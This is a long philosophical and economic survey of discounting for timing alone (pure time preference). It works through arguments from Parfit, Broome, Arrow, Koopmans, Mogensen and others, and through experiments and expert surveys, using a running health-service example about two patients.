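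The reply is ingenious, but the theory behind it is thin. Lloyd admits he does not yet know how to define the degree of overlap. It is also unclear why two people should owe each other more because they could influence the same events, especially if neither ever will. The theory also gives nearness no extra weight for beings that are not moral agents, who presumably include infants. Delay would then weaken the duty to cure adults but not the duty to cure babies, which is hard to believe.

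Even if Lloyd is right, his claim is about duties, not value. On many moral views, a father should save his own child even if saving two strangers would have a better result. Similarly, the person in the bunker might have a duty to save the nearer 5,000 people even though the later 6,000 deaths would be worse. The ρ in the Ramsey formula is about value, so a stronger duty to people nearer in time is not by itself a reason to raise it above zero.

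### One death against a billion

Lloyd agrees with his opponents that a constant rate cannot be right. The argument is as follows:

1. At any constant positive rate, the discount factor eventually falls below any number above zero, however small.
2. So there is some delay after which saving one person today takes priority over saving a billion people later.
3. No delay is long enough to justify that priority.
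4. So no constant positive rate is right.

A lower rate only postpones the problem. One death today outweighs a billion deaths about 700 years from now at 3 percent, 2,080 years at 1 percent, and 8,000 years at the 0.26 percent that would decide the bunker case. The objection does not apply to an uncertainty discount, which gives the billion people a tiny weight only if they are very unlikely to exist.

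Lloyd avoids this conclusion by letting the discount factor level off above zero. He reasons that everyone has a general duty to save others, whenever they live, and that nearness adds an extra duty. The general duty remains after the extra one fades. The argument from a billion deaths therefore defeats a constant discount rate but not every weight on timing, and it has little bearing on delays of a few years.

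Lloyd applies this to expensive medicines. Suppose a patented drug will become much cheaper in ten years, so a health service with a fixed budget could save more lives in total by waiting to buy it. The philosopher James Wilson estimated that a pure time preference would have to be at least 3 percent to justify buying the drug now. He rejected such a rate because it would leave a benefit in 100 years with less than 5 percent of its weight. Lloyd replies that someone could discount at 3 percent over the next decade and at a much lower rate after that. This answers Wilson's objection but gives no reason to choose 3 percent for the first decade.

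### When the judgement is made

Broome's main objection concerns the date from which we measure delay. A society that discounts for timing could use the same weights at every date, always counting earlier lives for more. But then people in the past would matter more than people alive now, and the further back they lived, the more they would matter. Broome doubts that anyone would accept this.

The alternative is to measure from the present, so that the weights shift as the present moves. Suppose a government in 2020 gives more weight to the people alive then than to those who will be born later, and chooses the policy that is best under those weights. By 2023 some of those people have died and others have been born, so the weights have changed. The government may now judge, correctly by its own standards, that it chose the wrong policy, and it could have predicted this in 2020. Broome thinks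 a rational government cannot make policy in this way. His objection would rule out discounting for timing at any rate, however low.

Discounting for timing alone can lead people to make choices they could foresee regretting. Greaves imagines a man, Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but gives a future doughnut 60 percent less weight for each day he has to wait. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday, which he weights at 0.4, over two on Wednesday, which he weights at 0.32 in total. On Tuesday he still prefers that choice. But on Wednesday he gives both days full weight and wishes he had waited.

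Ben regrets his choice but never tries to reverse it. Greaves suggests that foreseeable regret is arguably less bad than foreseeable backtracking, in which someone makes a plan knowing that she will later try to undo it. Discounting at a constant rate does not lead to backtracking, because the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as both get closer. Broome's objection is therefore less damaging to a government that discounts at a constant rate than it appears from his example.

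It is more damaging to Lloyd. Suppose that the discount factor falls from 1 to 0.5 over seventy years and then stays there. In the bunker case, the nearer deaths count as 5,000 and the later ones as 3,000, so a government should stop the nearer missile. If both launches were a century further away, the nearer deaths would count as 2,500 and the later ones still as 3,000, so the government should plan to stop the later missile. Once the century had passed, it should switch to stopping the nearer one. It would have learned nothing to justify the switch, unlike a government that lowers its estimate of an unknown hazard after a safe century.

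Lloyd accepts that duties can reverse like this, and argues that other duties do too. He imagines a man whose wife is an archaeologist and who sets up a charity to fund a museum for her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. After the second marriage he will have strong reason to spend the money on cancer research, but today he has reason to write a charter that will prevent that.

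This is a good answer to one part of Broome's case. Broome allows parents to favour their own children because a parent's point of view stays the same throughout life, whereas Lloyd's widower's point of view changes. But the widower's obligations change because his wife has died and he has remarried, while a government using Lloyd's discount would change its plans only because the date had come closer. It might decide today that, thirty years from now, it will hold back a new drug for another ten years to make it safer, but then release the drug immediately when the thirty years are up. A binding law could prevent this, but the later government would have no reason of its own to keep the law.

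It is hard to discount for timing alone without running into one of two problems, both of which a zero rate avoids. Under a constant positive rate, one death now outweighs a billion deaths far enough in the future. If the discount instead levels off over time, the preferred option can change just because time has passed.

### Bias towards the near within one life

Reversals of preference are familiar in private life. Parfit (1984) called the tendency behind them the "bias towards the near". He quoted David Hume, who always resolved a year ahead to choose the greater good, but felt drawn to whatever was closest when the time came.

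Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, describes someone who prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but two cookies in eight days to one in seven. Philosophers who believe in temporal neutrality, as Greene does, think the first choice alone is irrational if nearness influenced it. Economists usually object only to the combination, because no constant discount rate can produce both choices. The philosopher Craig Callender thinks neither the first choice nor the combination has to be irrational.

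The main argument for neutrality comes from the philosopher Meghan Sullivan. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, sets out a version of it:

1. A rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another.
2. Whether an experience comes soon or much later is an arbitrary difference.
3. A person with near bias responds to that difference.
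4. So near bias is irrational.

Like the argument from impartiality, this would rule out any weight on timing. Callender objects that the argument applies to no actual preference, because nobody has a preference based on time alone. People who think about later years also think about ageing, death and changes in what they will be able to enjoy. Greene answers that a preference can be partly arbitrary. Someone may choose the single cookie because it is both more certain and sooner, and the argument applies only to the influence of the second reason. This answer seems sufficient. Callender is right that the influences are hard to separate in practice, but that doesn't make all of them reasonable.

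A more basic reply is that preferences do not need reasons. Hume thought that reason cannot condemn a basic desire, even a desire for one's own lesser good. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson make the milder claim that some preferences have no reasons for or against them and are therefore permissible. Podgorski's example of Garfield shows how much this reply allows. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, even though pain feels the same to him on both days. He seems plainly irrational, but it is difficult to say why without assuming that preferences need reasons, and that assumption also casts doubt on near bias.

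Other philosophers try to justify near bias. A person may have less in common with herself in forty years than with herself next week, because her memories, beliefs and values will have changed, so perhaps she is justified in caring less about that later self. Podgorski points out that this would not be a discount for time, since a student who will go through a brief political phase may have more in common with himself in ten years than in two.

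He also doubts that such changes justify caring less about pain. He imagines a patient, Jekyll, who needs both a painful operation and a pill that will remove his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Jekyll should surely choose the shorter operation, even though the person who would suffer the longer one would have little in common with him.

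Most people prefer their pain to be in the past, and few philosophers object. Sullivan and Greene argued in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that those who reject near bias should also reject this preference and be neutral about all times. A patient who hopes that her painful operation is already over would then be making a mistake, and many people will find that harder to accept than the criticism of near bias. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides.

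Even if near bias is permissible, that does not settle the case of Alice and Bashir. A patient who impatiently chooses four healthy years now over five later bears the loss herself. If the health service treats Alice because her recovery comes sooner, the loss falls on Bashir, who may not be impatient at all.

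## The case for discounting for timing alone

Defenders of a positive ρ usually point to the ties between parents and children, the sacrifices that a zero rate would require, the difficulty of equal treatment when the future is endless, or the impatience that voters and investors already show. They rarely claim, as Lloyd does, that nearness in time matters in itself. Some of their arguments are good reasons to favour the present in some way, but it is a separate question whether any of them makes Bashir's recovery in ten years count for less than Alice's recovery now.

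### Children before remote descendants

Most people think that parents may put their own children ahead of strangers. The family tie weakens with each generation, from our children to our grandchildren and beyond, so perhaps the people alive now may give each generation a little less weight than the one before it. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, calls this discounting for kinship. The title refers to Stern's remark that this was the only ethical argument for a positive rate that he found at all persuasive.

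Caney argues from impartiality that it is wrong to care less about later people, because living later doesn't give anyone a lower moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower status. Caney's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his premise.

Parfit had two objections to turning kinship into an ordinary discount rate. First, he thought the discount should level off. Effects on our children may concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but it is hard to believe that the fifteenth generation matters more than the sixteenth. Second, he thought kinship should not reduce the weight of grave harms. If the American government resumed atmospheric nuclear tests and expected the fallout to kill several people, Parfit did not think it would be justified in moving the tests to the Indian Ocean so that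 the victims would be foreigners. He thought deaths among our remote successors should not be discounted either.

Mogensen accepts the levelling off, even though it means that successive generations will sometimes disagree about the same plan, which is Broome's complaint about discounting from a moving present. Mogensen thinks the requirement to be consistent applies only within a single mind. When two people disagree about a claim, neither is being inconsistent, and two generations are different people with different children. This is a good answer for plans that run over centuries, but a weaker one when a government reverses a plan after ten years, because most of the voters are still the same people.

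Mogensen's answer about grave harms is less convincing. He uses the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people would divert it, but not if the one were their own child, so kinship can affect which harms a person may cause. But this case is about parents, while Parfit's example was about a government choosing whom to expose to fallout, and a government that spared its own citizens in this way would still seem to be doing wrong. Mogensen also points out that large policies change who is born, so many distant people would not have existed without the policy that supposedly harms them.

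He then adds his own limits on the discount. He argues that kinship gives our relatives extra weight on top of what we owe everyone, so a descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. At 1.5 percent a year, well-being in 500 years has a weight of 1/1,710. Anyone who accepts that weight must also be willing to put one member of their own circle ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500, which a constant 1.5 percent rate reaches after about 417 years.

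Kinship is also a reason to discount only among a person's own descendants. A Norwegian choosing between helping poor people abroad now and helping poor people abroad in a century may be related to neither group, and would then have no ground for discounting. Because families differ, there would also be no single rate for everyone.

Mogensen tries to remove these two limits by treating all living people as one group. He imagines two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save two of three drowning people, but only by acting together. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, humanity as a whole may favour the next generation, which consists entirely of its children. From that point of view, no future people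 are strangers, so one discount rate could cover them all.

The floor under the discount still holds. Humanity as a whole has no living strangers, but that is only luck, since astronomers might have found people on another planet. Mogensen agrees that such luck should not decide how little weight we may give our descendants.

So kinship may well permit some favouritism towards nearer generations, though he thinks morality requires much less favouritism than it permits. This is not strictly a pure time preference, because the family tie differs as well as the date. Kinship also gives a health service no reason to treat Alice before Bashir, and it matters little for delays that are short compared with a generation.

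### How much the present owes

A small sacrifice today can benefit a very large number of later people. If their well-being counts in full, the present generation may have to give up most of what it has. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, tested this by asking how much of its income a society should save.

He used a model from Ramsey's 1928 paper in which capital earns a constant yearly return α, population is constant and the future has no end. The answer takes three steps.

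1. On the best path of saving, the return on capital equals the discount rate on consumption, ρ + ηg. If ρ is zero, then α = ηg, so consumption grows at α/η a year.
2. Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If society saves a share s of its income, capital grows at sα a year.
3. Setting sα equal to α/η gives s = 1/η.

The best share of income to save depends only on how quickly extra consumption loses value, not on the return. The few estimates of η that Arrow could find were 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two thirds of all income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and concluded that ρ must be positive. He very tentatively suggested about 1 percent.

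That rate relieves the strain less than one might expect. With a positive ρ, the same three steps give s = (1 − ρ/α)/η. The table shows the best share of income to save when capital earns 5 percent.

| ρ (percent) | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 percent | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.12 | 65 percent | 49 percent | 33 percent |
| 1 | 53 percent | 40 percent | 27 percent |
| 3 | 27 percent | 20 percent | 13 percent |

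With Arrow's figures of 1 percent for ρ and 1.5 for η, society should still save more than half its income. That will probably also seem too high to anyone who finds two thirds incredible. Raising η from 1.5 to 3 with no time preference reduces the share more than setting ρ at 1 percent does, and Greaves reports that Dasgupta, among others, prefers this solution. Others assume faster technical progress, which would make later people richer whether or not we save for them.

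Mintz-Woo has the related worry that trivial benefits to each future person could outweigh large and certain losses to people alive now, because future people will almost certainly far outnumber us. He hopes that discounting for probability will limit how much this requires people today to give up. But his estimate of 0.12 percent a year, in the second row of the table, hardly changes the answer in this model.

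Parfit rejected this approach. He thought that people who recoil from these sacrifices believe no generation has a duty to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, not that later benefits matter less and less. Suppose a government can prevent one of two catastrophes, at the same cost to people now. The smaller will kill 1,000 people in 50 years, and the larger will kill 10,000 people in 150 years. Since the cost is the same, excessive sacrifice is not at issue, and it seems clear that the government should prevent the larger one. But at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 10,000 deaths in 150 years count the same as about 520 deaths in 50 years, so the government would prevent the smaller one.

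This reply seems decisive against using a discount rate to limit sacrifice, but it does not refute the idea that sacrifice should be limited. Arrow ended up close to the same position. He thought that morality requires equal treatment of all generations but that nobody has to comply with it completely. Each generation may therefore give its own well-being extra weight, while treating distant later generations alike.

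Arrow also considered how such generations would behave. No generation can control what happens after it hands on its capital, and each saves expecting the next to favour itself too. Their choices therefore form a kind of game, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed in 1968. Under Arrow's simple assumptions, the generations save roughly as if everyone had applied a constant discount rate. A society's savings could therefore look like evidence of a steadily falling concern for later people, even if its members felt only a one-off preference for themselves.

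Greaves notes that the demand to save is harder to accept than the demand that rich people give most of their money to the poor, because the beneficiaries of saving will probably be richer than the savers. If a health service holds the heart treatment back for ten years to make it safer for later generations, the sacrifice falls on the patients who die in the meantime, who are among the worst off. If there is a limit to what anyone may ask of them, that would be a reason against a long delay, even if every later patient counts in full.

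### An endless future

A more technical argument for time preference assumes that there will be no last generation. In Arrow's simple version, only the first generation can invest, and whatever it gives up produces a small benefit in every later period. Suppose that it gives up one unit of well-being and every later year gains 0.001 units. After 1,000 years the gains have made up for the loss, and they continue for ever, so the investment is worth making. It would still be worth making if the yearly gain were a millionth of a unit. However much the generation invests, investing more would be better, until it has given up its entire income. A pure time preference of 1 percent avoids this conclusion, because at that rate the endless gains of 0.001 are worth 0.1 units in total, much less than the one unit given up.

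The American economists Tjalling Koopmans, in 1960, and Peter Diamond, in 1965, proved more general results. They studied ways of ranking endless sequences of well-being, with one level for each period or generation, and found that equal treatment conflicts with conditions that look harmless. Three conditions are enough to produce the conflict:

- Equal treatment: if two generations swap their levels of well-being, the sequence is exactly as good as before.
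- Sensitivity: if one generation gains and nobody loses, the sequence is better.
- Continuity: if sequences that are all exactly as good as the original come closer and closer to some further sequence, then that sequence is also exactly as good as the original. Two sequences are close when no generation's level differs much between them.

An example shows why no ranking can satisfy all three. Suppose the first generation in a sequence is at level 0, and every fraction between 0 and 1 is the level of some later generation. Consider fifty of those later generations, at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.50. If the first generation moves up to 0.50 and each of the fifty moves down by 0.01, these 51 generations have only exchanged levels, so by equal treatment the new sequence is exactly as good as the old one.

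With smaller steps of 0.0001, the first generation still gains 0.50, and 5,000 others lose 0.0001 each. The losses can be arbitrarily small because the future is endless and includes every fraction. The rearranged sequences can therefore get arbitrarily close to one in which the first generation gains 0.50 and nobody loses anything. Continuity implies that this sequence is only as good as the original, but sensitivity implies that it is better.

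Koopmans concluded that a continuous and sensitive ranking must show impatience. Arrow calls this result a "crushing answer" to those who want to treat generations equally. Koopmans still had an ethical preference for neutrality between them.

According to Mintz-Woo, Broome instead takes the result as a proof that the continuity condition is false. The example makes this look reasonable. The fifty generations together lose 0.50, and so do the 5,000, because smaller steps only spread the same loss over more people. The continuity condition measures closeness by the largest loss to any one generation, regardless of how many generations lose. Someone who thinks all generations count equally has good reason to consider how many lose, and so has no reason to regard the two sequences as nearly the same. Greaves adds that the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking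 can treat all dates equally if the continuity requirement is weaker.

Dropping continuity does not solve the problem of infinite totals. If well-being never ends, its undiscounted total may be infinite under every policy, in which case comparing totals cannot show which policy is better. This matters less when two policies differ only for a limited time. If a ten-year release delay changes people's lives for two centuries and has no effect after that, the difference in well-being between releasing now and releasing later is finite.

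Another answer is that the future is finite, because humanity will die out at some point. Even for those who accept Koopmans's conclusion, Dasgupta observed that any positive rate of time preference is enough, however small. Greaves gives the example of 10 to the power −100 percent a year. The argument therefore cannot justify a rate of 1 or 2 percent.

A yearly chance of extinction also makes the expected total of endless gains finite. With Stern's 0.1 percent chance, gains of 0.001 units a year have an expected total of about one unit, so the first generation's investment just breaks even. Mintz-Woo suggests using his probability-based rate to avoid the impossibility results, though he admits that they concern choices under certainty and that his rate was made for choices under risk. But a finite total can still be very large. If each unit of sacrifice brought 0.01 units a year, the same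 chance of extinction would leave an expected gain of ten units, and the worry about excessive sacrifice would return.

### When every date is beaten by a later one

In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock described a puzzle about an immortal person who owns a bottle of wine that improves every day. Whichever day she chooses to drink it, the next day would have been better, so no day is best. If she waits whenever waiting is better, she never drinks the wine, which is the worst outcome.

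Health economists met the same problem in practice. In 1983 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin showed that if analysts discount a health programme's costs at a higher rate than its benefits, postponing the programme always makes it look better value. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 100 lives whichever year it runs. The table discounts the cost at 5 percent a year and the lives at three different rates.

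| Years until the programme | Present value of the cost | Cost per life, lives at 0 percent | Cost per life, lives at 3 percent | Cost per life, lives at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,000,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| 10 | £613,900 | £6,140 | £8,250 | £10,000 |
| 50 | £87,200 | £872 | £3,820 | £10,000 |
| 100 | £7,600 | £76 | £1,460 | £10,000 |

If lives count equally whenever the programme saves them, waiting a century reduces the cost per life from £10,000 to £76, and waiting two centuries reduces it further. At 3 percent the cost falls more slowly, but it never stops falling. It stops only if analysts discount health at the same rate as money, and they have often cited this result as a reason to do so. Even then, the cost per life is the same at every date, so the calculation gives no reason to act now.

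However, the table depends on the unusual assumptions that the programme happens once, saves the same number of people on any date, and never becomes more expensive. If a treatment instead saves lives in every year after its release, delaying it loses benefits rather than postponing them. The cost of saving a life is also likely to rise as doctors' wages increase and health services use up the cheapest opportunities.

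When the assumptions hold, waiting is reasonable. If the health service invests its £1 million at 5 percent for ten years, it will have £1.63 million, and at the same price it can save 163 people instead of 100. The investment return pays for the extra 63. As Parfit warned, giving the later lives a lower weight would hide this, so it is better to count all 163 and ask how long the returns and the price can last.

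A risk of losing the wine can give it a best date, just as pure time preference can. Suppose the bottle has a yearly chance h of breaking, so that a plan to drink it in year t is worth e^(−ht) times the wine's value by then. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the wine's value grows by a larger percentage each year than h. If the wine is worth 1 today and gains 0.1 every year, its growth rate is 10 percent at first, 5 percent by year ten and 2 percent by year forty. If h is 2 percent, the best plan is therefore to drink it in year forty, which has an expected value of about 2.2.

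A hazard does not always produce a best date for drinking the wine. If the wine's value grows by 5 percent a year forever, as the health service's investment does, a hazard of 2 percent leaves expected growth of about 3 percent and no best date. With a hazard above 5 percent, the owner should drink the wine at once. A pure time preference of 2 percent would have exactly the same effects as a 2 percent hazard, giving a best date of year forty for the first wine and none for the second. The puzzle shows that something must eventually exceed the rate of improvement, but it gives no reason for that to be impatience.

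An unknown hazard can leave the steadily improving wine with no best date. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent a year, the bottle's chance of surviving never falls below one half, so the expected value grows without limit as the wine improves. Any positive ρ would restore a best date. Replacing the 0 with a tiny hazard would too, and is more realistic for a glass bottle, but at 0.01 percent a year the best date would be nearly 10,000 years away.

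The usual reply is that nothing keeps improving without limit. If the wine can never be more than twice as good as it is today, and the hazard is 2 percent a year, then drinking it now is better than any plan to wait longer than about 35 years, because by then the bottle is more likely than not to have broken. If there is no hazard and the wine approaches its ceiling without ever reaching it, there is still no best date, but the owner can choose one on which the wine is within 1 percent of that ceiling. Greaves reports a similar point by Gollier, that we can tell whether one option improves on another even when no option is best.

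### What voters and investors prefer

One argument for discounting for timing alone is that most people care less about the later years of their own lives, and a democratic government should respect that preference. On this view, officials who use a zero rate are being paternalistic.

Parfit replied that this argument confuses two questions. The first is whether a community is justified in caring less about the remote effects of its policies. The second is whether its government should override the community if it does. A belief in democracy is relevant only to the second, since few democrats think the majority is always right. If most citizens wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, that would not show that they were right not to care.

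A government may then have to apply a rate that its own officials consider mistaken. The strength of this obligation depends on who bears the loss. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues that if satisfying people's preferences is good in itself, a person's impatience counts for something even if it is groundless, just as a groundless love of a basketball team does. The argument does not extend to later generations, because the people who lose are then not the people who are impatient. Arrow similarly denies that decisions about the distant future can result from a social contract, since the present generation makes them alone.

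The argument from democracy is stronger for a drug release that might be delayed by a few years than for climate policy, because most of the patients affected are alive now and many can vote. Even so, people who need the treatment now could outvote those who will need it in ten years.

Another version of the argument looks at markets instead of votes. Interest rates show what people will accept in return for waiting, so perhaps governments should use them as discount rates. But an interest rate is not a measure of ρ. If saving is at the level people think best, the Ramsey formula gives

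ρ = interest rate − ηg.

The answer therefore depends on a guess about η and on a choice among many market rates. Arrow cites studies that put the real return on American corporate investment at 10 percent in 1972 and 7 percent in 1992. He also notes that short-term Treasury bills, the nearest thing to a riskless investment, returned an average of 1 percent after inflation between 1889 and 1978. If η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, a 10 percent return implies a ρ of 7 percent, while a 1 percent return implies a ρ of −2 percent, which would mean that people give later well-being more weight than earlier well-being. Most of the gap between the two returns presumably reflects the risk of corporate investment.

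Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons economists give for basing discount rates on interest rates. Like philosophers, he rejects three, but he thinks philosophers have misunderstood the fourth, which comes from the theory of market efficiency. An outcome is efficient in this sense if nobody can get an outcome they prefer without someone else getting one they like less.

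Suppose that someone living a century from now would pay $100 for slightly cleaner air, and that someone today could provide it by driving less. At an interest rate of 3 percent, $5.20 invested now will grow to $100 by then. The future person's offer is therefore worth $5.20 today, and an efficient tax on the driver would include $5.20 for the harm to that person, not $100. This calculation converts money at one date into money at another and requires no view about whose well-being matters more.

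Kelleher cautions that the right interest rates are the ones an efficient economy would have, which are probably not the ones we observe, because nobody has yet priced the pollution. Economists also usually assume that people today have the right to pollute, so future people would have to pay them to stop. An outcome can be efficient under that assumption and still treat future people badly.

Another defense of a positive ρ is to deny that it implies anything about the value of later lives. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers ascribe to economists a commitment they need not accept. As Mogensen explains it, philosophers assume that economists rank possible futures by how good they are from an impartial point of view. A lower weight for later people would then mean that their well-being matters less. But economists may instead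 be ranking futures by which one a society should choose, all things considered, and that ranking can allow for family ties or limits on sacrifice.

This is a fair defence of what economists may mean, and Kelleher concludes that pure time preference might still be justified in some circumstances, though he also sets out a final argument that would defeat it if sound. The critics Greaves cites reply that a single discounted total expresses such permissions poorly, and that it would be clearer to rank the futures impartially and state the permissions separately. The example of the two catastrophes supports them. A government that prevents the smaller one because of a 3 percent discount rate has chosen badly even if its ranking was only a guide to choice, since neither family ties nor a limit on sacrifice need favour the earlier victims. A health service that treats Alice first could likewise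 say that it is following its voters' wishes and does not think Bashir's recovery is worth less, but it would then owe Bashir an explanation of why those wishes should decide who is treated first.

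## What experiments, expert surveys and official rules say about the two rates

A health service that wanted to follow its voters' impatience would first have to measure it, which is difficult because a promised later payment is also less certain. Suppose a researcher offers someone £100 today or £110 in four weeks, and she takes the £100. She may be impatient, but she may also suspect that the researcher will forget to pay or run out of funds. If she thinks the chance of not being paid is above about 9 percent, the £100 is worth more on average, and she should take it even if she has no time preference. An analyst who ignores her doubts will conclude that she discounts by at least 10 percent every four weeks, which compounds to about 245 percent a year.

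Researchers can try to make the later payment more trustworthy. They can also add the same known risk to both payments and see whether the choice changes. Let p be the stated chance that either payment is made, and let D be the weight she gives to the later one because of the delay, including any private doubts. The two options are then worth

sooner: p × 100

later: p × D × 110.

Multiplying both by p doesn't change which is larger, so someone who discounts only for timing and probability should make the same choice at every p.

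### Experiments on risk and delay

In *Immediacy and Certainty in Intertemporal Choice* (1995), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma asked people in the Netherlands to choose between 100 guilders now and 110 in four weeks, or between 100 guilders in 26 weeks and 110 in 30 weeks. Some people chose between certain payments, and others between payments with a 90 or 50 percent chance of arriving.

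| Chance of each payment | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 82 percent | 37 percent |
| 90 percent | 54 percent | 25 percent |
| 50 percent | 39 percent | 33 percent |

When the payments were certain, most people took the money now rather than wait four weeks, but they would wait the same four weeks if both dates were half a year away. When the payments had only a 50 percent chance of being made, this difference almost disappeared. Much of the appeal of immediate money therefore seems to come from its certainty rather than its timing.

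The table cannot show how much pure time preference is left. A third of people still chose the smaller, earlier sum when both payments were risky and far away. They may have been impatient, or may have thought the later payment was less likely to arrive than the researchers said. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by answering carelessly.

The economist Yoram Halevy used these results in *Strotz Meets Allais* (2008), which proposes a model but reports no new experiment. He assumes that every future payment faces a small, constant hazard, and that people show what psychologists call the certainty effect, meaning they dislike losing certainty more than the probabilities justify.

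As a simplified example of the model, suppose someone has no pure time preference and believes a payment has a 1 percent chance of falling through in any four weeks. She values any uncertain payment at 10 percent less than its expected value.

1. If both payments are certain on paper, 100 now is worth 100 to her. The 110 in four weeks is worth 0.9 × 0.99 × 110, or about 98, so she takes the money now.
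2. If both payments are half a year away, both are uncertain and both lose the same 10 percent. Only the extra 1 percent hazard separates them, so she waits for the 110.
3. If both payments have a 50 percent chance, both are again uncertain, even the immediate one, and she waits.

These are the majority choices in the table for certain payments and for payments with a 50 percent chance. Unlike Sozou's explanation, this one works even if the hazard is known. Halevy's model also allows for ordinary time preference, so it shows only that the change of mind doesn't require time preference, not that people have none. Only part of her caution is an uncertainty discount. The hazard justifies taking off 1 percent, and the other 10 percent comes from a dislike of doubt.

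James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger ran a more demanding test with real money in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2012). Eighty students each made 84 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between a payment in one week and another four or eight weeks after that. Tokens were usually worth more on the later date. To make both payments equally trustworthy, the experimenters paid nothing on the day of the experiment, sent a small thank-you payment on each date, and gave every student a professor's card to use if a payment failed to arrive.

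When both payments were certain, students put every token on a single date in about four fifths of their decisions. When each payment had a 50 percent chance, they did so in only about a quarter and usually split the tokens between the dates. If the equal probabilities cancelled out, the two sets of decisions would have matched. Students also favoured a certain payment over a risky one by more than the probabilities warranted. Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people value certain and uncertain money differently, so an analyst can't learn how someone treats delay by studying how they treat risk.

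The main criticism is that the experimenters drew the two risky payments separately. By splitting her tokens between the two dates, a student could cut her chance of winning nothing from 50 percent to 25 percent. She had no such reason to split them when both payments were certain. Stephen Cheung (2015) repeated the experiment with a single draw that decided both payments, and the difference between certain and risky choices fell by about half. The difference disappeared when he asked people to choose from a list of pairs instead of dividing tokens. In the same year, Thomas Epper and Helga Fehr-Duda argued that known errors in how people judge probabilities could explain the original pattern.

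Support for the claim that risk and delay involve wholly separate ways of valuing money depends partly on the experiment's design. Certainty still affects choices about delay, and a study that does not control for it will overstate impatience.

Newer work suggests that some of the apparent impatience comes from difficulty with arithmetic rather than from time preference or doubt. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea asked people to value sums that shrank by a fixed percentage at each step, with the remainder paid immediately. This involves the same arithmetic as valuing a delayed payment, but without the delay. People made nearly the same errors as they do with real delays, undervaluing sums that shrank over a few steps and overvaluing those that shrank over many. A discount rate that falls with the length of the delay may therefore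 partly reflect trouble with compound interest.

Experiments like these use small sums and delays of weeks or months. They can show that a measured discount rate reflects several things at once, but they are a poor guide to the right rate for Alice and Bashir. People can also borrow or save, so their choices about money may not match how they feel about earlier and later well-being.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

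Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking experts for ρ directly. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje did this in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). They identified 627 economists who had published on discounting, and 197 answered. They asked for the right discount rate on consumption over at least a century, and for each part of the Ramsey formula separately.

The same four researchers later asked philosophers identical questions. Twenty-nine of the 46 philosophers they approached replied, but only 15 of these gave any numbers (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*). The table combines those results with figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*.

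| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who gave a value for ρ | 180 | 14 |
| Mean ρ (percent) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Median ρ (percent) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Commonest ρ (percent) | 0 | 0 |
| Share who answered 0 (percent) | 25 | 64 |
| Mean discount rate on consumption (percent) | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Median discount rate on consumption (percent) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The mean is a poor summary of either group's views on ρ. Nine of the 14 philosophers must have answered zero, so the other five averaged about 2.5 percent. Replacing one or two of the philosophers could change their mean a lot. The median and the most common answer are more reliable, and they show that most of these philosophers reject pure time preference, while economists are divided.

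The respondents agree much more about the overall rate. When asked which rates they would be comfortable recommending, 77 percent of the economists and all but one of the philosophers gave a range that included 2 percent. Fewer than two thirds of either group would accept 3 percent.

This agreement partly comes from disagreements about ρ and η that cancel out. In their climate calculations, Nesje and colleagues use a median philosopher with a ρ of 0.075 percent and an η of 1.25, and a median economist with a ρ of 0.5 percent and an η of 1. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the philosopher's discount rate is about 2.6 percent and the economist's is 2.5. But relief from pain does not lose value as people get richer, so only ρ applies to it. Relief a century away keeps 93 percent of its weight for the philosopher and 61 percent for the economist. A consensus on 2 percent for money therefore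 doesn't help in choosing a rate for a medicine whose benefits are measured in well-being.

Some respondents included extinction risk in ρ. One economist wrote that pure time preference should probably reflect a catastrophic risk of "0.2% or so". A philosopher who mostly rejected discounting for time thought it reasonable to shoehorn existential risk into the rate. According to the earlier version, this kind of risk was the most common reason either group gave for a ρ above zero.

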